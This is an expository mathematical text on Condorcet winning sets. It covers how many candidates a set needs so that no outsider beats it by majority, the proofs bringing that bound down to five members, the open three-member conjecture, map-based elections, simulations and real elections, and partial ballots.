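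We can use the same halving method that built a cycle-free list earlier, but at each step keep the candidates that no pick has beaten yet instead of the beaten ones. Starting from 14 candidates, the first pick beats at least seven, which leaves at most six. The second beats at least three of the other five, which leaves at most two, and the third beats the last one. With m candidates, this takes at most ⌊log₂(m + 1)⌋ picks.

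| Candidates | Members that are always enough |
|---|---|
| 3–6 | 2 |
| 7–14 | 3 |
| 15–30 | 4 |
| 31–62 | 5 |
| 63–126 | 6 |

If the number of voters is even, we can set one voter aside, find a winning set for the rest, and add that voter's first choice. At least half of all voters already prefer some member of the set to any given outsider, and the voter we set aside brings the total to a majority. With an even number of voters, the set therefore needs at most one more member than the table shows.

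For most ballots, this simple argument does at least as well as the guarantee of five members, which is better only with at least 63 candidates and an odd number of voters, or at least 31 candidates and an even number of voters. But halving alone does not show that the number of members needed stays below some fixed limit as candidates are added, and in 2015 Elkind and colleagues believed that no such limit existed.

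### An election that needs three members

They could prove only that some elections need three. Their example has 15 candidates, whom we can divide into a Red, a Blue and a Green team, each with members numbered 1 to 5. Every voter ranks the teams in one of three orders:

- Red > Blue > Green
- Blue > Green > Red
- Green > Red > Blue

Each voter ranks the members of every team in the same order, either 12345, 23451, 34512, 45123 or 51234. There is one voter for each of the 15 combinations of a team order and a number order.

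No pair is a winning set. If both members are Red, any Green candidate defeats them, because 10 of the 15 voters rank the Green team above the Red team. If the pair is Red 2 and Blue 4, Red 1 defeats them. Ten voters rank Red above Blue, and four-fifths of those voters rank number 1 above number 2, so eight voters prefer Red 1 to both. Every other pair loses in one of these two ways.

One candidate from each team forms a winning set, because an outsider can be ahead of all three only on the five ballots that rank the outsider's own team first.

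Pairs fail by a wider margin when the teams are larger. With 100 candidates per team and 300 voters, the challenger gets 99% of two-thirds of the vote, or 66%. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues (2024) note in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* that for sets of k members, the same kind of construction can bring the challenger's support as close as we like to 2/(k + 1). For three members, this limit is half. With four teams, a set of three members from different teams can keep every outsider just below 50%, so making the teams larger never produces an election that needs a set of four.

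Smaller elections can also need a set of three candidates. Christian Geist used software for solving logic problems to find one with six candidates and six voters, and showed that no smaller one exists. This example depends on exact ties, since a pair fails if three of the six voters prefer an outsider to both members. With an odd number of voters, the halving table shows that at least seven candidates are necessary. Cervone, Hardin and Zwicker found an example with seven candidates and 21 voters.

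### From 32 members to five

The first limit that did not depend on the number of candidates was 32 members. It follows from a 2020 result by Jiang, Munagala and Wang on choosing committees, although they did not state it in those terms. Charikar and colleagues reduced the limit to six in 2024, and Song and colleagues to five in 2025.

All three proofs begin with a lottery over sets of candidates. If an opponent draws an outsider from a known lottery over candidates, we can draw the k members of our set independently from the same lottery. Each of the k + 1 draws is equally likely to be a given voter's favourite, so the chance that the voter strictly prefers the outsider to all our members is at most 1/(k + 1). The minimax theorem, which also guarantees a von Neumann winner, then gives a single lottery over sets that works against every outsider: on average, at most 1/(k + 1) of voters strictly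 prefer the outsider to all members of the set. For k = 1, this is a lottery over single candidates, like the von Neumann winner.

It is hard to turn a lottery over sets into one fixed set. In the 15-candidate election, some lottery over pairs keeps every outsider's average support below a third, yet for each individual pair some outsider has a majority. Jiang, Munagala and Wang built the set in stages. They drew half of its members, then chose the rest for the quarter of voters who liked that half least. This works well for large sets, but a set of six has few members to divide among stages.

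Charikar and colleagues drew the whole set at once. They also changed the game so that the opponent had to name an outsider and a limited group of voters, and the opponent gained only from voters in that group. Song and colleagues replaced the game with a market in which each voter has a random income and faces personal prices for the candidates. The table compares the resulting guarantees. Its second column gives the level that the team construction can approach, so no general guarantee can be lower.

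| Members | Support an outsider can approach in some elections | Limit from the 2024 proof | Limit from the 2025 proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 79.8% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 67.4% | 61.5% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 58.9% | 52.8% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 52.6% | 46.5% |
| 6 | 28.6% | 47.7% | 41.8% |

Before 2024, nobody had ruled out an election in which every pair of candidates has a third whom 99% of voters prefer to both.

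### Why five members are enough

Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, give a version of the five-member proof that doesn't use the market. This version again uses a lottery over single candidates. It defines a voter's rank for a candidate as the probability that the voter prefers that candidate to one drawn at random from the lottery.

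Suppose a voter ranks A > B > C > D and the lottery picks them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. D's rank is 0, because the voter ranks nobody below D. C's is 0.4, the chance of drawing D. B's is 0.5 and A's is 0.8. We can picture the candidates as blocks laid end to end from worst to best along a line of length 1. Each block is as long as the candidate's probability, and the candidate's rank is the point where the block starts.

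For a chosen number t between 0 and 1, the proof requires a lottery in which no candidate, inside or outside the final set, has a rank above t for more than a fraction 1 − t of the voters.

For each voter, the blocks that start at t or later fit into the last 1 − t of the line, so a randomly drawn candidate has a rank of at least t with probability at most 1 − t. Averaged over the draw, a candidate therefore has such a rank for at most a share 1 − t of voters. Suppose the lottery draws only candidates who have such a rank for the largest number of voters. The average then equals the largest share any candidate has, so that share is also at most 1 − t.

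The ranks depend on the lottery. If we move probability towards the candidates with the most high ranks, the ranks change, and other candidates may then have the most. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some lottery is consistent with the ranks it produces.

A candidate covers a voter if everyone the voter prefers to that candidate has a rank above t. In the picture, this means the candidate's block ends beyond t. Such blocks take up at least 1 − t of the line, so a random draw covers any given voter with probability at least 1 − t.

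If we draw k candidates independently, the chance that none of them covers a given voter is at most tᵏ. The expected share of uncovered voters is therefore at most tᵏ, so at least one possible set of draws leaves no more than that share uncovered. We take that set, which may have fewer than k members because the same candidate can be drawn more than once.

**Adding up the losses.** Suppose a voter prefers some outsider to every member of the set. Either no member covers this voter, or a member does and the outsider's rank with this voter is above t. At most tᵏ of the voters are in the first position and at most 1 − t in the second. The share who prefer the outsider to the whole set is therefore at most

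1 − t + tᵏ.

Raising t reduces the number of voters who can rank an outsider above t, but may leave more voters uncovered. For a set of k members, the combined limit on these two groups is smallest when t = k^(−1/(k − 1)). With five members, t is about 0.669, and the groups are limited to 33.1% and 13.4% of voters. The total is at most 46.5%, less than half, so the set is a Condorcet winning set. With four members, the best t is about 0.630 and the combined limit is 52.8%, so the argument doesn't guarantee a winning set of four. This doesn't show that any election needs five, because the calculation assumes that both groups are as large as possible and never overlap.

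In the three-voter cycle, the actual result is much better than the formula guarantees. Take a lottery that gives A, B and C a third each, and let t be 1/2. Each voter's ranks are 2/3 for their first choice, 1/3 for their second and 0 for their last. A voter's first and second choices cover them, but their last doesn't. Draws of A and B cover all three voters, and only the voter who puts C first gives C a rank above 1/2. So at most a third of the voters can prefer C to both A and B, while the formula for two members allows up to 75%.

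The proof shows that a suitable set exists but gives no quick way to find the lottery. This matters little in practice, because a computer can test every set of five. There are 2,002 such sets with 14 candidates and about 75 million with 100.

### The gap between three and five

To show that three members aren't always enough, one would have to find an election in which every set of three fails. Adding another layer of cycles to the team example, an obvious way to try to build one, doesn't work, because Elkind and colleagues proved that combining a cycle with any other election in this way never requires more than three members.

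An election whose smallest dominating set is large can still have a winning set of just two candidates. McGarvey's standard method for producing a chosen set of head-to-head results uses two voters for each result and a fixed order of the candidates. If X should beat Y, one voter ranks X first, Y second, and the others in the fixed order. The second voter ranks the others in reverse order, followed by X and then Y. The two ballots cancel out in every other contest. However complicated the results are, the first and last candidates in the fixed order form a winning set, because nearly every voter ranks one of them above almost everyone else.

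Zilberstein, Martins and Berker (2026), in *MILP the Gap*, searched for a counterexample by computer. Geist's earlier search had to fix the number of voters and covered elections with at most 12. The new program instead varies the share of the electorate that holds each ranking, which covers every possible number of voters at once. It also selects a challenger for each set of a given size and looks for the shares that maximize the challenger's support against the best set.

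With up to eight candidates, there is always a set of three that no outsider beats. An outsider can get at most 40% of the vote against the best set of three when there are seven candidates, and at most 44.4% when there are eight. Nine candidates can be ranked in 362,880 ways, and the program found no useful limit in the roughly 23 hours allowed per run.

The halving table already guarantees three members for up to 14 candidates if the number of voters is odd, so the new information here is mainly about even electorates. Halving also implies that in any counterexample with nine to 14 candidates, at least one set of three fails by an exact tie. If every set of three instead faced an outsider whom more than half the voters preferred, copying all the voters several times and adding one more would give an odd electorate with the same property, which is impossible. A counterexample in which every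 set of three loses to a majority therefore needs at least 15 candidates.

To reach longer lists, Zilberstein and colleagues replaced each candidate with an endless cycle of near-copies, much like the teams in the 15-candidate example. With up to six such groups, the worst case for a set of three is the known limit of 50%. They also proved that an outsider's support never needs to exceed 2/(k + 1) when the set contains at least eight-ninths of the candidates, but sets that large have little practical use.

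The evidence now favours the conjecture that three members always suffice. This would follow from a broader conjecture, which Zilberstein and colleagues credit to Charikar's group, that 2/(k + 1) is the right limit for sets of every size. Epoch AI attributes the three-member conjecture to the same group in *Condorcet Winning Sets*, an entry in its collection of unsolved problems. Epoch AI invites anyone to submit an election in which every winning set has at least four members, and a program checks each set of three. The problem was unsolved in late August 2026, and Zilberstein and colleagues still described it as open in mid-October. Such an election would disprove the three-member conjecture, so the fact that no one is known to have found one is weak evidence that the conjecture is true.

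### Voters and candidates on a map

*Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (de Azevedo and Hennebelle, 2026) shows that four members are enough when voters and candidates are points in a plane and each voter prefers candidates who are closer in a straight line. Such an election may have no Condorcet winner, as in the earlier example of tax rates and defence spending.

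The proof relies on a geometric result from 2023 by de Berg and van Wordragen. It shows that for any group of voters on a map, one can place four markers so that every convex region containing more than half the voters contains at least one marker. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

We choose the candidate closest to each marker, which gives a set of at most four. The voters who prefer an outsider to a given member of the set all lie on the outsider's side of the straight line halfway between the two. Those who prefer the outsider to every member are on that side of every such line, and so lie in a convex region. This region can't contain a marker, because the outsider would then be closer to that marker than the candidate we chose as the closest. The region therefore contains at most half the voters.

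De Azevedo and Hennebelle count a set as successful even if exactly half the voters prefer an outsider. The stricter definition, which requires fewer than half, gives the same result when the number of voters is odd.

Four candidates are also enough if distance means the sum of the differences on the two issues, or only the larger difference. Lassota, Vetta and von Stengel, who established this, claimed in an earlier version of their work that three were enough, but have since corrected the number to four. Charikar and colleagues repeated the earlier figure in 2024. Three are enough for these two kinds of distance when the voters choose from among themselves, as when a neighbourhood association elects representatives from its residents.

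For straight-line distance, three members would always suffice if three markers, like four, could reach every convex region containing more than half of the voters. So far, three markers are known to reach every convex region containing more than 8/15 (53.3%) of the voters, so the proof falls just short. On a map, there is always a single candidate against whom no rival gets more than two-thirds of the vote. With arbitrary rankings, every candidate may face a rival whose support is arbitrarily close to 100%.

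### Random and real elections

Elections that need a set of three candidates seem to be very rare. Under impartial culture, where every ranking is equally likely, a voter prefers a given outsider to both members of a pair a third of the time, so in a large electorate the outsider's support will be close to 33%, well short of half. Elkind and colleagues prove that a given pair fails with probability at most m·e^(−n/24) for m candidates and n voters. With ten candidates and 1,000 voters, this bound is less than one in 10¹⁶.

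They also simulated 666,000 elections with 15, 50 or 100 candidates and between 10 and 101 voters. In every election, one or two candidates were enough to form a set that no outsider beats.

| Candidates | Voters | Condorcet winner exists | Two members needed | Smallest dominating set has three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 101 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 100 | 9.9% | 90.1% | 13.2% |
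| 100 | 101 | 9.3% | 90.7% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.3% | 94.7% | 24.4% |

Removing one voter makes a large difference to dominating sets, because an even electorate can have ties and a member doesn't dominate a candidate it ties with. Ties also make a Condorcet winner less likely, so an even electorate more often needs a second member in its winning set. It never needed a third in these simulations.

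Real public elections need even fewer members, since about 99% have a Condorcet winner. Two of the 538 American elections described earlier do not, and two members are enough in both. In Minneapolis, Arab, Gordon and Worlobah each beat both of the remaining candidates, and any two of the three include someone who beats the third. In Oakland, the three official candidates had 8,227, 8,190 and 10,015 first choices out of 26,432. With only three candidates, an outsider's support against the other two is the outsider's share of first choices. Resnick had the largest share, at 37.9%, which is less than half, so any two of the three form a winning set.

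### What membership of a winning set means

In a large random election, almost every pair of candidates is a winning set, so belonging to one is weak evidence of a candidate's strength. A winning pair can even include a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival. Suppose three voters rank A > D > B > C, B > C > A > D and C > A > D > B. C and D form a winning set, although all three voters prefer A to D.

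Elkind and colleagues suggest choosing the pair whose strongest outsider has the least support. In their simulations, usually only one or two pairs meet this criterion. The rule is maximin when applied to single candidates, but when applied to pairs it can exclude a Condorcet winner. In the earlier five-voter example, it chooses A and B because C, the Condorcet winner, has only one vote against them, while any pair that includes C leaves an outsider with two votes. The rule is therefore a poor way to fill a single office, but it makes sense for a shortlist or a committee whose members are supposed to suit different voters.

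The definition may be too weak for larger committees. Song and colleagues argue that if a committee has 20 members, most voters preferring at least one of them to an excluded candidate hardly justifies the exclusion. They propose comparing the outsider with each voter's second, third or later favourite on the committee, which requires more members. If at least half the voters must prefer their second-favourite member to any given outsider, 19 members always suffice, and some elections need at least five.

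### What carries over to partial ballots

The theorem assumes complete rankings, but it also gives a bound for partial ballots. For any completion, meaning any way of filling in the missing preferences, there is a set of at most five candidates such that no more than 46.5% of voters prefer any one outsider to the whole set. A completion never contradicts a ballot, so voters who are certain to prefer an outsider to every member of the set also do so in the completion. At most 46.5% of voters can therefore be certain to prefer any one outsider to the whole set.

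The halving argument carries over in the same way. The 2002 election in Meath had 14 candidates and 64,081 ballots, an odd number, so there is a set of three candidates with no outsider whom half the voters certainly prefer to all three, even though the average ballot listed fewer than five names.

Different completions may lead to different sets, but each set has this property. A set with one member has it exactly when that candidate passes the earlier test for a possible Condorcet winner, which requires that there be no rival whom half the voters or more certainly prefer. When no single candidate passes, the theorem guarantees that some set of five or fewer has the property.

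The guarantee is only that no outsider has certain support from half the voters, not that a majority has stated a preference for the set. Suppose 100 voters each list just one of 100 candidates, and no two list the same one. For any set of five candidates and any outsider, one voter certainly prefers the outsider to all five, and five voters certainly prefer a member of the set to the outsider. The other 94 voters listed neither the outsider nor anyone in the set. If they all preferred the outsider, the set would lose 95–5.

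A set is safe in every completion only if, for each outsider, more than half the voters are certain to prefer some member of the set to that outsider. In this example that takes 51 members, so no fixed number of members can guarantee a safe set. The first choices of any majority of voters form a safe set, provided that each of those voters has named a first choice, but that set may be very large.

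When voters concentrate on a few candidates, a much smaller set can be guaranteed to be a winning set. In an earlier example, 40 voters name only A, 35 name only B and 25 name only C. No list of two or three candidates has a necessary Condorcet winner, but A and B form a winning set in every completion because 75 voters put one of them first and so prefer that candidate to C.

The same is true in Oakland, where all three candidates are possible Condorcet winners. But filling in the missing preferences can't change anyone's first choice, so any two of the three form a winning set in every completion.
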